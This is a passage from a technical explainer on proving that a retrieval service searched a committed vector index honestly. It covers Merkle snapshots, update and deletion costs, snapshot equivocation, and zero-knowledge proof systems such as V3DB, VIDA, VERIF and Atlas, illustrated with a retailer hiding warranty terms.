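Qiu and colleagues' system, V3DB, commits to a finished IVF index with PQ compression. Its proofs need a fixed number of steps, so the provider first gives every list the same length. It chooses a maximum length, moves passages from overfull lists to nearby lists with room, and fills the remaining slots with padding. In the MS MARCO test, 8,192 lists of 2,048 slots gave 16.8 million slots for 8.8 million passages, so almost half the slots were padding. The balancing moved 43,733 passages, or about 0.5%, and hardly affected the results. The relevant passage was among the top ten for 36.0% of queries, compared with 36.1% for an ordinary index.

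The provider then calculates the commitment from the bottom up:

1. For each slot, it hashes the list number, the slot number, a flag that marks the slot as real or padding, the content to return, and the compressed vector.
2. It combines the slot hashes of each list in a Merkle tree.
3. It hashes each list's root together with the list number and the cluster's centre.
4. It combines these hashes in a second Merkle tree, whose root covers the whole layout.
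5. It hashes the codebooks separately.

The Merkle root and the codebook hash together form the snapshot's public identifier. The list and slot numbers prevent the provider from moving a passage to a list that the search won't read. If the hash left out the flag, the retailer could hide the warranty terms by marking their slot as padding, which the search treats as further away than any real passage.

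The identifier doesn't cover everything in the first table. Qiu and colleagues publish the search parameters separately and take the question's embedding as given, so the retailer would have to commit to the embedding model in its manifest. They also let each application decide what to store in a slot. If the retailer stored only a document number, it could still rewrite the document, so it should store the text or a hash of it.

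Graph indexes allow a similar commitment. In *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a Merkle tree in which each leaf is a hash of an item's identifier, neighbour list and vector. The data owner signs the root together with the entry point.

### The cost of an update

Editing a document in a plain Merkle tree requires few new hashes. A tree over 2²⁰ documents, about a million, has 20 levels above the documents. If the retailer edits the warranty terms, it hashes the new text and then recalculates one hash on each level, for a total of 21. The other two million hashes stay the same. An edit that shifts the text after it can affect several passages, but updating ten neighbouring passages requires only about 40 hashes.

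V3DB's layout could allow something similar. If an edited passage stays in its list, the retailer would need 26 new hashes: one for the slot, 11 up to the root of the list, one to add the centre, and 13 up to the root of the layout. Qiu and colleagues instead have the provider repeat the balancing and padding after a change and publish a new identifier. Building the index for the 8.8 million passages took them 11 minutes with settings chosen to reduce the computation needed for proofs, and 59 minutes with settings chosen for accuracy. Changing single slots would be faster, but the centres and codebooks would still reflect the old documents. If the retailer started to sell coffee machines, the passages about them might all go into a few kettle lists and fill them.

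An edit affects more entries in a graph index. *Revisiting the Index Construction of Proximity Graph-Based Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2024) explains that HNSW also adds links from the chosen neighbours back to the new item, so their neighbour lists change too. With 32 links, one new document can change 33 leaves of the Merkle tree, requiring at most about 700 new hashes in a tree over a million items. A computer can calculate these in well under a second.

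The designs that make graph proofs efficient may be slower to update than a plain Merkle tree. Zhou and colleagues assume that the owner builds the index once, and don't discuss updates. Avramov and colleagues preprocess the whole index so that each later proof is short, but they don't give a procedure for updates either. The preprocessing time grows with *N* log *N* for *N* items, which is on the order of 20 million steps for a million items, and the provider may have to repeat much of this work after every change. An edit in a plain Merkle tree of that size takes about 20 steps.

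These requirements limit how often a provider can publish a snapshot. If a build takes an hour, the retailer can publish every night but not every minute. When a recall notice arrives at nine in the morning, the retailer can wait for the next snapshot, but customers may use a dangerous kettle for another day. It can instead add the notice to the live index at once, but then nobody can check that day's answers against a commitment.

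The retailer could avoid this choice by keeping the day's changes in a small second collection. The assistant would search all of it alongside the main index, and the retailer would merge the two every night. The second collection could also list withdrawn documents so that the assistant ignores them. A Merkle tree over a few hundred documents takes almost no time to rebuild, so the retailer could publish a new root with every change. An auditor would then need both identifiers to repeat a search.

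For less urgent changes, how often to publish depends on how fast the collection changes. A shop that edits only a few documents a week could publish weekly.

### Stale and conflicting snapshots

A provider can also misuse old snapshots. V3DB's proof exposes a retailer that claims to search the June snapshot but searches the one from May. If the retailer instead gives the customer the May identifier and tells her it is current, the proof is still valid because the results match that identifier. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave each application to decide which snapshots are authorised.

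The retailer could also equivocate, which means giving different people different roots at the same time. After cutting the warranty to one year, it could answer customers from the new snapshot and show the regulator the old one.

Qiu and colleagues suggest signed manifests, optionally backed by a public log, but they don't design either. To prevent the use of stale snapshots, a manifest needs at least a serial number and an expiry date. If the retailer publishes every night, each manifest might expire after 25 hours, and the customer's software would reject the May manifest in June. In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, the data owner signs only the Merkle root and the entry point, without an expiry date, which is enough for an index that never changes. But if the owner replaced the index, a dishonest cloud service could keep using the old root and entry point, because the old signature would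 still be valid.

The retailer can still sign two manifests with the same serial number, but anyone who obtains both can use the signatures to prove that it cheated. A public log makes it much more likely that someone will notice. The retailer adds every manifest to the log, and the customer's software accepts a manifest only with a proof that the log contains it. The regulator can then read the same log and find both versions. The log's operator might still show the customer and the regulator different logs, as with website certificates. They can detect this by comparing a single root for the whole log, which is easier than comparing every snapshot.

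It also matters who runs the log. Dzialo stores hashes on a private blockchain with three nodes, run by a company's IT, information security and compliance departments. Dzialo concedes that the distributed trust is "theatrical" if one person controls all three nodes. Separate control makes it harder for an employee to alter records secretly, but it helps the retailer's customer less, because all three departments belong to the company she wants to check. She needs a log that someone else runs, or at least one that outsiders copy regularly.

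### Deleting documents from old snapshots

Auditors want old snapshots kept, but a company may be legally required to delete some of their contents. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data. Suppose the retailer's index includes a complaint letter with a customer's name and address, and she asks the retailer to delete it. The retailer can easily leave the letter out of the next snapshot, but earlier snapshots still contain it. If the retailer destroys those snapshots, it can't prove answers that are challenged later, because V3DB produces a proof only after a challenge and needs the snapshot to do so.

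Storing the text separately from the hashes solves part of the problem. Dzialo's system keeps the full text in encrypted local storage and puts only hashes on the blockchain, where a retraction adds a new record and leaves the old ones in place. A company that did the same could erase the letter and keep its hash. The old Merkle root would remain valid, and membership proofs for all other documents would still work, because they use the letter's hash, not its text.

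The hash that remains after a document's text is deleted could still reveal the text if it is predictable, because anyone with the hash can check guesses against it. An ordinary membership proof also includes the hash of a neighbouring document, which the customer then sees. The retailer therefore needs to include a separate random value in each document's hash and delete that value along with the text.

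A deletion makes old searches harder to repeat. V3DB recalculates the root of each list it reads from all the slots in that list. If one slot's contents are gone, the retailer can no longer prove any search that read the list, even one that didn't return the letter. One deletion would affect about 1 in 128 past searches if each search reads 64 of 8,192 lists and questions are spread evenly. If the slot contains only a hash of the text and the 8-byte compressed vector, the retailer can delete the letter, keep the slot and still prove every search. Lawyers would have to judge whether those 8 bytes count as personal data.

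The retailer could also use a duty to delete as an excuse to remove embarrassing documents. It could reduce suspicion of this by logging each deletion's position, date and legal reason, so that an auditor can at least count the deletions and ask about them. It can also state in each manifest how long it will keep the snapshot. A shop with a two-year warranty might keep snapshots for a little over two years and then destroy them all on schedule.

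### Commitments to badly built indexes

A commitment fixes an index whether or not the index is good. Qiu and colleagues describe their identifier as "binding rather than endorsement". The retailer could publish the second graph from the example above, in which the search never reaches the warranty terms. The Merkle tree would contain the correct text of the terms, and every search would follow the published procedure, but the customer would still get only the returns policy. Avramov and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the quality of the index either, although they note that existing techniques could show that its links connect similar items.

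In a cluster index, the retailer could hide the warranty terms in a distant list. An auditor who found them there couldn't be sure anything was wrong, because V3DB's balancing also moves some passages out of their nearest lists. In one test with a million image descriptors, it moved 39,345 of them, or almost 4%.

An auditor with access to the snapshot can look for hidden documents by searching for each document with its own embedding. In the second graph, a search for the warranty terms would stop at the returns policy, showing her that the terms are hidden. She can also rebuild the index from the recipe, if the retailer committed to one, and compare the roots. But a match proves only that the retailer followed its recipe. The retailer may have tried a thousand random seeds and published the one that made the warranty terms hardest to find. To rule this out, it could publish the root of its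 documents first and then take the seed from a public random draw that it can't influence. No choice of seed helps if the retailer leaves the recall notice out of its collection, since the commitment covers only the documents it included.

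## How can a search service prove that it searched honestly?

After the retailer commits to a snapshot, a customer may still doubt that the assistant searched it properly. A Merkle proof can't settle this, because it covers only the documents she received, and her complaint is about one she didn't. The retailer needs a proof that also covers the documents it left out.

### The exact claim

Qiu and colleagues define the claim for V3DB as a check that anyone can run:

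Verify(*com*, *q*, (item₁, …, item*ₖ*), π) = 1 or 0

Here *com* is the snapshot's public identifier, *q* is the question's embedding, the items are the returned list, and π is the proof. If the result is 1, the published search procedure gives exactly this list for *q* on the snapshot that *com* identifies.

The proof stops the retailer from reading 32 lists when it promised 64, or from dropping the warranty terms from a list it did read. It doesn't guarantee that the results are the best matches, because the proof is still valid if the warranty terms are in a list that the agreed procedure doesn't read.

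A proof that no better match exists would have to compute the distance from the query to every stored vector. Qiu and colleagues' largest test had 8.8 million passages, each stored as 384 numbers, so the proof would have to include about 3.4 billion multiplications, which is far too many.

### Verification objects

Database researchers worked on this problem long before language models used search. In their usual setting, an owner builds and signs an index, a service answers queries from it, and a client checks the answers. With each answer, the service sends a verification object, extra data from the index that lets the client check the answer against the owner's signature.

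Yang, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2008), in *Spatial Outsourcing for Location-based Services*, require an answer to be sound, meaning that every record in it comes unmodified from the owner's database, and complete, meaning that no valid result is missing. Membership proofs are enough to prove soundness. They also describe an earlier method of proving completeness, which relies on sorting.

Suppose the owner sorts its kettles by price before building the Merkle tree, and a customer asks for those between £30 and £40. The service returns the kettles at £32 and £38. It adds the nearest ones outside the range, at £27 and £45, with Merkle proofs for all four. The proofs show that the four kettles are next to each other in the tree, so the service can't be hiding one at £35.

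Yang and colleagues extend the idea to maps. Their index groups nearby points into rectangles and those rectangles into larger ones, up to a root that the owner signs. Each entry stores a rectangle and a hash of its contents. Suppose a customer asks for the three nearest repair shops. The service sends every point in the small rectangles that the search opened, plus the outline and hash of each rectangle that it skipped. The customer draws a circle around herself that just reaches the third shop, then checks three things:

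1. The circle contains no other point that she received.
2. No skipped rectangle overlaps the circle.
3. The hashes combine to give the signed root.

If the service wants to hide a nearer shop, it can open the shop's rectangle, which shows her the shop, or skip it, which leaves a rectangle that overlaps her circle. If it shrinks the rectangle, the hashes no longer match. The drawback is that she also learns the locations of shops that aren't in her answer.

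*Authenticating the Query Results of Text Search Engines* (Pang and Mouratidis, 2008) uses the example of a patent database. An attacker who breaks into the server might remove his own patents from the results so that competitors don't find them, change the ranking, or add fake patents to discourage rivals. The paper calls a result correct if its documents are in order of score and no omitted document scores higher than the last one listed.

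The search engine keeps a list for each word of the documents that contain it, with a weight for each document. A document's score is the sum of its weights for the query words, each multiplied by the word's importance. The client could check a result from the complete lists, but the longest list in the collection of 172,961 news articles has 127,848 entries. The service therefore sends only the beginning of each list, with evidence that the owner certified it.

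The beginning of each list can be enough because the owner sorts the lists by weight. Suppose a customer wants the one best match for "kettle leaks", and both words are equally important. The warranty terms come first in both lists, with weights of 0.5 and 0.6, for a score of 1.1. The next weights are 0.1 and 0.2. No other document can score more than 0.3, so the customer doesn't need to see the rest of either list. Pang and Mouratidis add that she can keep the proof as an audit trail for decisions based on the search.

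*Verifying Search Results Over Web Collections* (2012) describes a proof that a search engine omitted no matching page from its collection. The proof grows with the query and its result, but not with the number of pages in the collection. It doesn't show that the collection matches the live web.

### Repeating a graph search with less data

These methods don't transfer well to embeddings. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly every rectangle would overlap the customer's circle, so the service could skip almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues also point out that an approximate search doesn't guarantee the true nearest neighbours. Their scheme, VIDA, instead lets the client check that a cloud service followed the agreed search through a graph index. The service might otherwise stop each search early to save computation.

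The simplest check is to repeat the search. In the earlier graph, the search goes from the delivery charges to the returns policy and then to the warranty terms. The service sends the customer the embedding and list of neighbours for every document the search compared with the question, along with Merkle proofs. Her software then follows the same path. If the service leaves out the warranty terms, her software finds them listed as a neighbour of the returns policy but has no record for them, so it rejects the answer.

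This works but requires a lot of data. In a test by Zhou and colleagues on about a million texts, each with an embedding of 3,072 numbers, the verification object for one query was 77.6 MB. Embeddings made up 93.1% of that, which is nearly 6,000 embeddings at four bytes per number.

VIDA avoids sending them. The squared distance between a document's embedding *x* and the question's embedding *q* is

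‖*x*‖² + ‖*q*‖² − 2⟨*x*, *q*⟩

where ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x* and ⟨*x*, *q*⟩ is the inner product. The customer knows *q*, and the owner can calculate ‖*x*‖ in advance and include it in the signed index. She then needs only the inner product, which is a single number, and a proof that the service calculated it correctly. For this proof, the index also stores a short commitment to each embedding.

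A separate proof for each of several thousand documents would be slow, so VIDA combines them. Suppose *q* = (2, 1) and the search compared it with (1, 2) and (3, 1). The inner products are 4 and 7. The service takes a random number *r*, say 10, multiplies the first embedding by *r* and the second by *r*², and adds them:

10 × (1, 2) + 100 × (3, 1) = (310, 120)

The inner product of this vector with *q* is 740, which equals 10 × 4 + 100 × 7. The customer can combine the commitments in the same way, so one proof about the combined vector covers both documents.

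If the service knew *r* in advance, it could cheat by claiming 14 and 6, since 10 × 14 + 100 × 6 is also 740. VIDA prevents this by calculating *r* as a hash of the commitments and the claimed inner products. Changing the claims then changes *r*, so the totals almost certainly no longer match.

VIDA also arranges the Merkle tree to follow the graph's links, so documents that the same search visits tend to share hashes. A variant, VIDA-Q, uses compressed embeddings to show that some documents are too far away to matter, and proves exact distances only for the rest.

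Zhou and colleagues compared VIDA with ANNProof, an earlier scheme that sends whole embeddings. At the highest accuracy they tested, VIDA was 6.6 times faster from question to verified answer and transferred 99.2% less data. The speedup depends on the connection. At 4G speed, ANNProof took 16.7 seconds and VIDA took 0.63. When both schemes used compressed embeddings, ANNProof took 3.6 seconds and VIDA took 0.82. Compression slowed VIDA, probably because the client still has to download the compressed embeddings.

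For a query that returned 400 results over a faster connection, VIDA-Q took 519 milliseconds. ANNProof took 6,109 milliseconds without compression and 1,506 with it, and the compressed figure is the fairer comparison. But VIDA-Q's index takes the owner about 5.5 times as long to build.

VIDA assumes an honest owner, so it suits a retailer that wants to check its cloud service. A customer could use it to check a retailer that runs its own search, but she would see part of the retailer's index. The verification object contains the identifiers of the visited documents, their neighbours, the lengths of their embeddings and the inner products. A competitor could learn more by asking many questions. Each inner product gives one linear equation for the numbers in an embedding, so 3,072 sufficiently different questions that reach the same document would let the competitor calculate its whole embedding.

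### Why search is hard to fit into a zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof can keep the index secret, but the provider first has to express the search as a circuit, a fixed set of equations made of additions and multiplications. The proof shows that the provider knows hidden values that satisfy all the equations.

An ordinary program can choose between two calculations and run only one. A circuit has to include both. If they give *x*₀ and *x*₁, and a hidden bit *b* decides between them, the circuit contains the equations

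*b*(*b* − 1) = 0 and *y* = (1 − *b*)*x*₀ + *bx*₁

The first constraint forces *b* to be 0 or 1, and the second selects the result. If each of the two calculations takes a thousand steps, the program runs only one of them, but the circuit contains both, for a total of two thousand steps. For the same reason, a circuit that looks up one entry in a table of 256 may have to include all 256 entries.

Comparisons also take a lot of computation, because additions and multiplications don't directly show which of two numbers is larger. V3DB subtracts one number from the other, adds a power of two and splits the result into bits. To compare 7 with 2 using five bits, it calculates 7 − 2 + 16 = 21, which is 10101 in binary. The leading 1 means 7 is not smaller than 2. For 4 and 7, it gets 13, or 01101, and the leading 0 means 4 is smaller. Real distances need dozens of bits, and the circuit has to check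 each bit. Sorting a long list inside the circuit requires a huge number of these comparisons.

### Proving the top two of four

The provider can avoid most of this work by sorting outside the circuit and proving only that the result is right. Suppose the four documents have these distances from the customer's question, where a smaller distance means a better match:

| Document | Distance |
|---|---|
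| Opening hours | 9 |
| Returns policy | 4 |
| Delivery charges | 7 |
| Warranty terms | 2 |

The search should return the warranty terms and the returns policy. The provider supplies the reordered list 2, 4, 9, 7, in which only the first two numbers have to be in order. The proof then has to show that this list contains the same four numbers as the original and that the right two come first.

A product check shows that the numbers are the same. It takes a random number α, subtracts each distance from it and multiplies the results. With α = 11, the original list gives

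(11 − 9)(11 − 4)(11 − 7)(11 − 2) = 2 × 7 × 4 × 9 = 504

and the reordered list gives 9 × 7 × 2 × 4, which is also 504. Suppose the retailer wants to hide the warranty terms and replaces their distance with a second 9, so that its list is 4, 7, 9, 9. The product is now 7 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 112, and the check fails. This false list would pass only if α were 4, 7 or 9. Real systems choose α from an enormous range after the provider has fixed its list, so the chance of such luck is negligible.

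The retailer might instead keep all four numbers but put the wrong ones first, as in 4, 7, 9, 2. The product is still 504, so the proof also needs a boundary check, which shows that the returned distances are in order and that the last is no larger than any distance left out. For the honest list, this means 2 ≤ 4, 4 ≤ 9 and 4 ≤ 7. The false list fails because 7 is larger than 2.

If V3DB ran the product check on the distances alone, the retailer could attach the warranty terms' distance to the delivery charges. V3DB therefore uses another random value to combine each item and its distance into a single number, and runs the check on these combined numbers.

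### V3DB's five steps

V3DB uses these checks twice, to choose the lists and then to choose the passages. The figures in this table include padding and are for Qiu and colleagues' accurate settings on the 8.8 million passages.

| Step of the search | Amount of work | How the circuit checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the distance from the question to every cluster centre | 8,192 distances | Recalculates them |
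| 2. Choose the closest lists | 64 of 8,192 | Product and boundary checks |
| 3. Build tables of distances to the codebook entries | 131,072 table entries | Recalculates them |
| 4. Add up the table entries for each slot | 131,072 slots with 8 entries each | Shows that each value comes from the tables |
| 5. Choose the best passages | 10 of 131,072 | Product and boundary checks |

The tables in step 3 save time because the search can reuse them for every passage in a list. Suppose a compressed vector had only two pieces, stored as codebook entries 3 and 1. If the tables give a distance of 5 for entry 3 in the first piece and 2 for entry 1 in the second, the passage's distance is 5 + 2 = 7.

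Step 4 involves about a million such lookups. V3DB lets the provider do them outside the circuit and then proves that it invented none of the values. Suppose the table contains 2, 5 and 8, and the provider claims to have looked up 5, 2 and 5. It sorts its values and places the table entries beside them:

| Looked-up value | Table entry |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 |

Each looked-up value must equal either the table entry beside it or the looked-up value above it. A false value such as 6 would match neither. Product checks confirm that both columns are reorderings of the originals. In V3DB, each value also includes its list, its piece and its codebook entry, so the provider can't use a genuine distance in the wrong place.

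The circuit also recalculates the hashes of the codebooks, the centres and the lists it reads, which ties all five steps to the published snapshot.

The checks require far fewer comparisons than sorting inside the circuit. A simple sorting method would need about 520,000 comparisons to choose 64 of 8,192 lists, while the boundary check needs 8,191. Sorting would need about 1.3 million comparisons to choose the ten best passages, while the check needs 131,071.

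Qiu and colleagues measured the difference by building a second version of V3DB that does the sorting and the lookups inside the circuit.

| Test | Proving time, inside the circuit | Proving time, with the new checks |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately tiny | 0.27 s | 0.29 s |
| 8,192 slots | 2.85 s | 0.79 s |
| 65,536 slots | 527 s | 24 s |

In the largest test, V3DB was about 22 times faster and needed 40% less memory, although it still used 447 GiB. The client verified a proof in about 11 milliseconds. The gain depends on the size of the search, since the new checks saved nothing in the tiny test. Even the largest test used an index far smaller than a typical company's. Qiu and colleagues stopped there because the slower version couldn't handle more on their server with 1 TiB of memory.

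Proving time rises in jumps because the proof system pads every circuit to a power of two. On a million image descriptors, increasing the number of lists from 1,024 to 2,048 made the circuit only 32% larger, but that pushed it past 2¹⁸ (262,144) equations, and the proving time doubled from 6.4 to 12.9 seconds. A provider can therefore save a lot of time by choosing settings that keep the circuit just below a power of two.

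### VeriRAG and VERIF

*VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at providers that skip the search or exaggerate the quality of their data. Like V3DB, it proves an approximate search and avoids checking a complete sort. It also uses an optimised method for looking up vectors and merges chunks of the documents, which reduce the computation needed for the proof while keeping the language model's answers accurate. On a 37 GB dataset, a proof took 96 seconds to produce and 3 seconds to verify.

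*VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides proofs for searches of a cluster index that stores its vectors uncompressed, without codebooks. The search scores each passage in the chosen lists by its full vector. The proof also covers the text that the search passes to the language model, so the retailer couldn't run an honest search and then give the assistant different passages.

Many proof systems require the provider to commit to every intermediate score. VERIF turns claims about the scores directly into claims about inner products with the vectors in the snapshot, without committing to the scores. It also selects the best items without reordering them. For example, to select the two smallest of the distances 9, 4, 7 and 2, a provider could mark 4 and 2, then prove that exactly two distances are marked, that the marked ones are below 5 and that the others are above it. VERIF was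 up to 86.5 times faster and needed up to 99.1% less memory than an optimised version of the same search in Plonky2, the general-purpose proof system that V3DB uses.

V3DB treats the question's embedding as public, which is fine if the customer is checking her own question, but an auditor who checked it would see the embedding too. *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines verification with a search that hides the question from the provider as well.

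### Proofs made only on challenge

Even with these improvements, a proof takes far longer than the search itself. Qiu and colleagues estimate that one proof for the 8.8 million passages takes 126 seconds on a server with 256 cores. If the retailer answers 10,000 questions a day, proving one day's answers would take that server more than two weeks.

V3DB therefore produces a proof only when someone challenges an answer. A service that relies on protected hardware has to run every search inside it, in case someone asks about that search later.

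An auditor can detect cheating by challenging a random sample of answers instead of checking every one. Suppose 1% of the retailer's answers come from a dishonest search. A single random challenge misses the cheating with probability 0.99, and 300 challenges all miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one false answer. The server would take ten and a half hours to produce the 300 proofs.

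The number of challenges she needs depends on how often the retailer cheats, and hardly at all on how many questions it answers.

| Share of false answers | Random challenges for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One failed proof exposes the retailer, so a moderate penalty can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose the retailer gives 100 false answers in a month, and each saves it a £30 repair. It gains £3,000 but has a 95% chance of being caught, so a penalty of about £3,200 would cancel the expected profit.

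Sampling is much weaker against rare cheating. If the retailer deceives one customer in a million, 300 random challenges will almost certainly miss her answer, but she can catch the deception by challenging that answer once herself.

This works only if the retailer cannot predict the challenges. If it knew that the auditor checked only Monday's answers, it could cheat on Tuesday, so the auditor should choose which answers to challenge at random, and only after the retailer has given them. The retailer also has to sign each answer together with the question's embedding and the snapshot's identifier. Otherwise, when challenged, it could claim that it had returned the warranty terms all along and prove that honest answer instead of the one it gave.

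The retailer must also keep each old snapshot for as long as customers can challenge its answers, because it can't produce a proof without one.

Finally, refusing to produce a proof must count against the retailer. Qiu and colleagues don't try to prevent a provider from refusing. Without a penalty, the retailer can prove the 297 honest answers in a sample of 300, blame a technical fault for the other three and appear to have a perfect record. A contract could set a deadline of a few days, which leaves time to repair a broken server, and count any proof still missing after that as failed.

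## Can the proofs cover large graph indexes, and what do they cost?

V3DB, VeriRAG and VERIF all prove searches of cluster indexes, but many companies use an HNSW graph instead. A cluster search chooses its clusters once and can't look outside them. A graph search uses the distances measured so far to decide where to look next, so it often finds matches that a cluster search misses. Deciding each step this way also makes a graph search much harder to prove.

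### Why a graph search is hard to prove

A provider can prove that it chose the smallest distances without repeating the sort, because the product and boundary checks need only the result. A graph search has no such shortcut, because an honest search can miss the best match. In the earlier example with badly linked documents, the search stopped at the returns policy, although the warranty terms were a better match. A check on the quality of the result would reject this honest answer. The provider therefore has to prove that the agreed search leads to this result, and Avramov and colleagues argue that this requires re-executing the whole search.

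The proof therefore has to cover every step, but a circuit has a fixed size and the number of steps depends on the question. The search also keeps lists that change as it runs. In the bottom layer of the graph, it keeps the *ef* closest documents found so far (*ef* is a public setting). It also keeps a queue of documents whose neighbours it hasn't examined yet and a record of every document it has seen.

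At each step, the search takes the closest document from the queue and measures the distance from the question to each of that document's new neighbours. If a neighbour is closer than the furthest document in the kept set, the search adds it to both the set and the queue. If the set is then too large, the search removes its furthest document. The search stops when the closest document in the queue is further from the question than every document in the kept set.

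A circuit that copied this procedure would need room for the longest possible queue. It would also have to process the neighbours one at a time, because each one can change the distance threshold for the next.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless encode the HNSW search directly in *zkRAG*. They designed a special check for changes to the queue, and proving time grows in proportion to the length of the search. With a million vectors of 128 numbers each, a typical proof took 50 seconds on a single processor thread. They report that this is over 1,000 times faster than existing methods.

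Avramov and colleagues' system keeps the graph's layers separate, and they say its proofs reveal how many steps the search took on each layer. One customer would learn little from this, but a competitor who asked many questions might learn something about how the retailer's documents are linked.

### Atlas: moving work to preprocessing

Avramov and colleagues' own system, Atlas, rearranges the search before proving it. The provider commits to three tables, one each for the embeddings, the upper-layer links and the bottom-layer links. For each document the search visits, the proof must show that its embedding and links come from these tables. With their settings for a million vectors, a search computes fewer than a thousand distances. But with most lookup methods, the provider's work grows with the size of the whole table, so it would have to process a million rows to prove about a thousand.

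Atlas avoids this with an existing method called cq, short for "cached quotients". Suppose a table contains 2, 5 and 8, and the provider looks up 5, 2 and 5. It first commits to how often it used each entry: once, twice and never. The proof then takes a random number γ and compares two sums. With γ = 1, they are

1/(1 + 5) + 1/(1 + 2) + 1/(1 + 5) = 2/3

for the lookups and

1/(1 + 2) + 2/(1 + 5) + 0/(1 + 8) = 2/3

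for the table. If the provider replaced the 2 with an invented 6, the lookups would include the fraction 1/(γ + 6), which no entry in the table can supply. The sums would then differ for almost every γ.

The unused 8 adds nothing to the second sum. In a table with a million rows, almost all the terms are zero, and the provider can skip them. It still has to prove that the remaining terms come from the committed table, but it can calculate the data for that proof in advance, one piece per row. For each question, it combines only the pieces for the rows it used.

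On an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, this preparation took 9.6 seconds per column for a million vectors and 1,411 seconds per column for 100 million. The embedding table has 129 columns in both cases, one for the document's identifier and 128 for the embedding. If the processor handles them one after another, the table alone takes about 21 minutes for a million vectors and 51 hours for 100 million. A retailer with a million passages could therefore prepare a new snapshot every night, but a service with 100 million would need several processors to do the same.

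### Atlas: one walk with a fixed number of steps

An HNSW search drops to the next layer when it finds no closer neighbour. A circuit with a separate walk for each layer would have to allow for the longest walk on every layer.

Atlas joins all the layers above the bottom one into a single graph. Each document has a copy on every layer where it appears, with a link from each copy to the one below. The search moves to a closer document if it can, and breaks ties by choosing the lower layer. A document's copies all have the same embedding, so they are equally far from the question. The search therefore moves down exactly when the ordinary search would, after it has run out of closer neighbours.

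Suppose there are three upper layers and a walk can take up to 8 steps on each, but almost all searches take at most 12 steps in total. Separate walks need room for 24 steps, while the merged walk needs room for only 15, which covers the 12 steps and three moves down.

The provider sets one limit for this walk and another for the search in the bottom layer. A search that reaches its limit stops and returns the best documents it has found. Avramov and colleagues tested limits high enough for 95% of searches, which cut the length of the record that had to be proved by 13% to 57%. On collections whose vectors were already whole numbers, the share of queries that found the true nearest neighbour stayed within 0.8 percentage points of that for an ordinary HNSW search. The proof covers the limits as part of the procedure, and a customer should check them because a retailer that set them very low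 could prove every search and still give poor results.

### Atlas: one set of candidates

Atlas also removes the queue. In an example from Avramov and colleagues, the search keeps two documents, at distances 5 and 8 from the question, then examines neighbours at distances 3, 7 and 9.

| Order | What happens | Kept set | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 9 | 3 replaces 8, so 7 and 9 are too far away | 3, 5 | 3 |
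| 7, 3, 9 | 7 replaces 8, then 3 replaces 7 | 3, 5 | 7, 3 |

Both orders give the same kept set, because it always ends up with the two closest documents. The second queue still contains the document at distance 7, but this extra entry never changes the result. The document is further away than everything in the kept set, so the search stops when the document reaches the front of the queue. By then, the search has examined every closer candidate.

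The search can therefore mark which documents in the kept set it has already examined instead of using a queue, and it can add all the neighbours at once. In the example, it combines 5 and 8 with 3, 7 and 9, keeps 3 and 5, and discards the rest. Product and boundary checks show that no entry has disappeared and that everything discarded is at least as far away as everything kept. With 32 neighbours and a kept set of 32, the work per step grows with 32 + 32 = 64 instead of 32 × 32 = 1,024.

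Atlas checks the whole search together instead of running a separate set of checks for every step. It labels each entry with its step number, which stops the provider from using an entry from one step in another.

The provider also marks each neighbour that the search has seen before, so that it doesn't enter the kept set twice. A dishonest retailer might keep the warranty terms out of the results by marking them as already seen when they first appear. Atlas therefore requires the provider to name an earlier step where the document appeared, and the warranty terms have no such step. The retailer could also fill the kept set with copies by marking an old document as new, so Atlas checks that no document is marked as new more than once.

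### Proving times

Avramov and colleagues measured proving times on a server with a 96-core processor. For each collection, they used the smallest settings that found the true nearest neighbour for more than 90% of queries.

| Vectors | Numbers per vector | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 128 | 0.80 s | 16.5 kB | 40 ms |
| 10 million | 128 | 1.22 s | 16.5 kB | 50 ms |
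| 10 million | 96 | 1.83 s | 14.5 kB | 58 ms |
| 50 million | 128 | 1.99 s | 16.5 kB | 71 ms |
| 100 million | 128 | 1.98 s | 16.5 kB | 70 ms |
| 1 million | 960 | 36.66 s | 75.5 kB | 1,940 ms |

Proving a search over a collection 100 times as large takes about 2.5 times as long. Searches over 50 million and 100 million vectors take the same time to prove because both fit in a circuit of the same size.

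The length of the vectors matters far more. The 36.66 seconds is partly due to the 960 numbers per vector, but that collection also needed a wider and longer search to reach 90%. Text embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so this row may be the best guide for a retailer.

### Comparisons with other systems

Avramov and colleagues, who built Atlas, also compared it with three earlier systems. For zkRAG and VeriRAG, they ran Atlas on processors that were only similar to those in the earlier papers, so small differences in speed mean little.

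| Compared with | Test | Earlier system | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkRAG | 1 million vectors, one thread | 51.5 s | 18.6 s |
| V3DB | 1 million vectors, true nearest neighbour for half of queries | 29.2 s | 0.64 s |
| VeriRAG | Questions from SQuAD | F1 of 46.9 in 6.6 s | F1 of 60.3 in 2.5 s |
| VeriRAG | Questions from TriviaQA | F1 of 41.1 in 38.7 s | F1 of 51.3 in 3.2 s |

F1 is a score out of 100 for how closely the words of the model's answer match those of a reference answer.

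V3DB found the true nearest neighbour for at most half of the queries, whatever its settings. Avramov and colleagues attribute this to the compression of its vectors. VERIF, which doesn't compress its vectors, isn't among the systems they compare.

Zhang and colleagues report that VERIF proved a search of 32 million image vectors in 5.90 seconds and a search of 8 million text vectors of 768 numbers each in 11.57 seconds. Atlas looks faster for short vectors, but VERIF may be faster for long ones. The two teams used different machines and collections, so these results are not a direct comparison.

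An assistant that reads several passages also depends less on finding the single nearest neighbour, so the quality of its answers is a better measure. Avramov and colleagues tested answer quality by giving Atlas's search results to Qwen2-7B, a small open language model. With the most thorough search settings they tried, each proof took 13.3 seconds.

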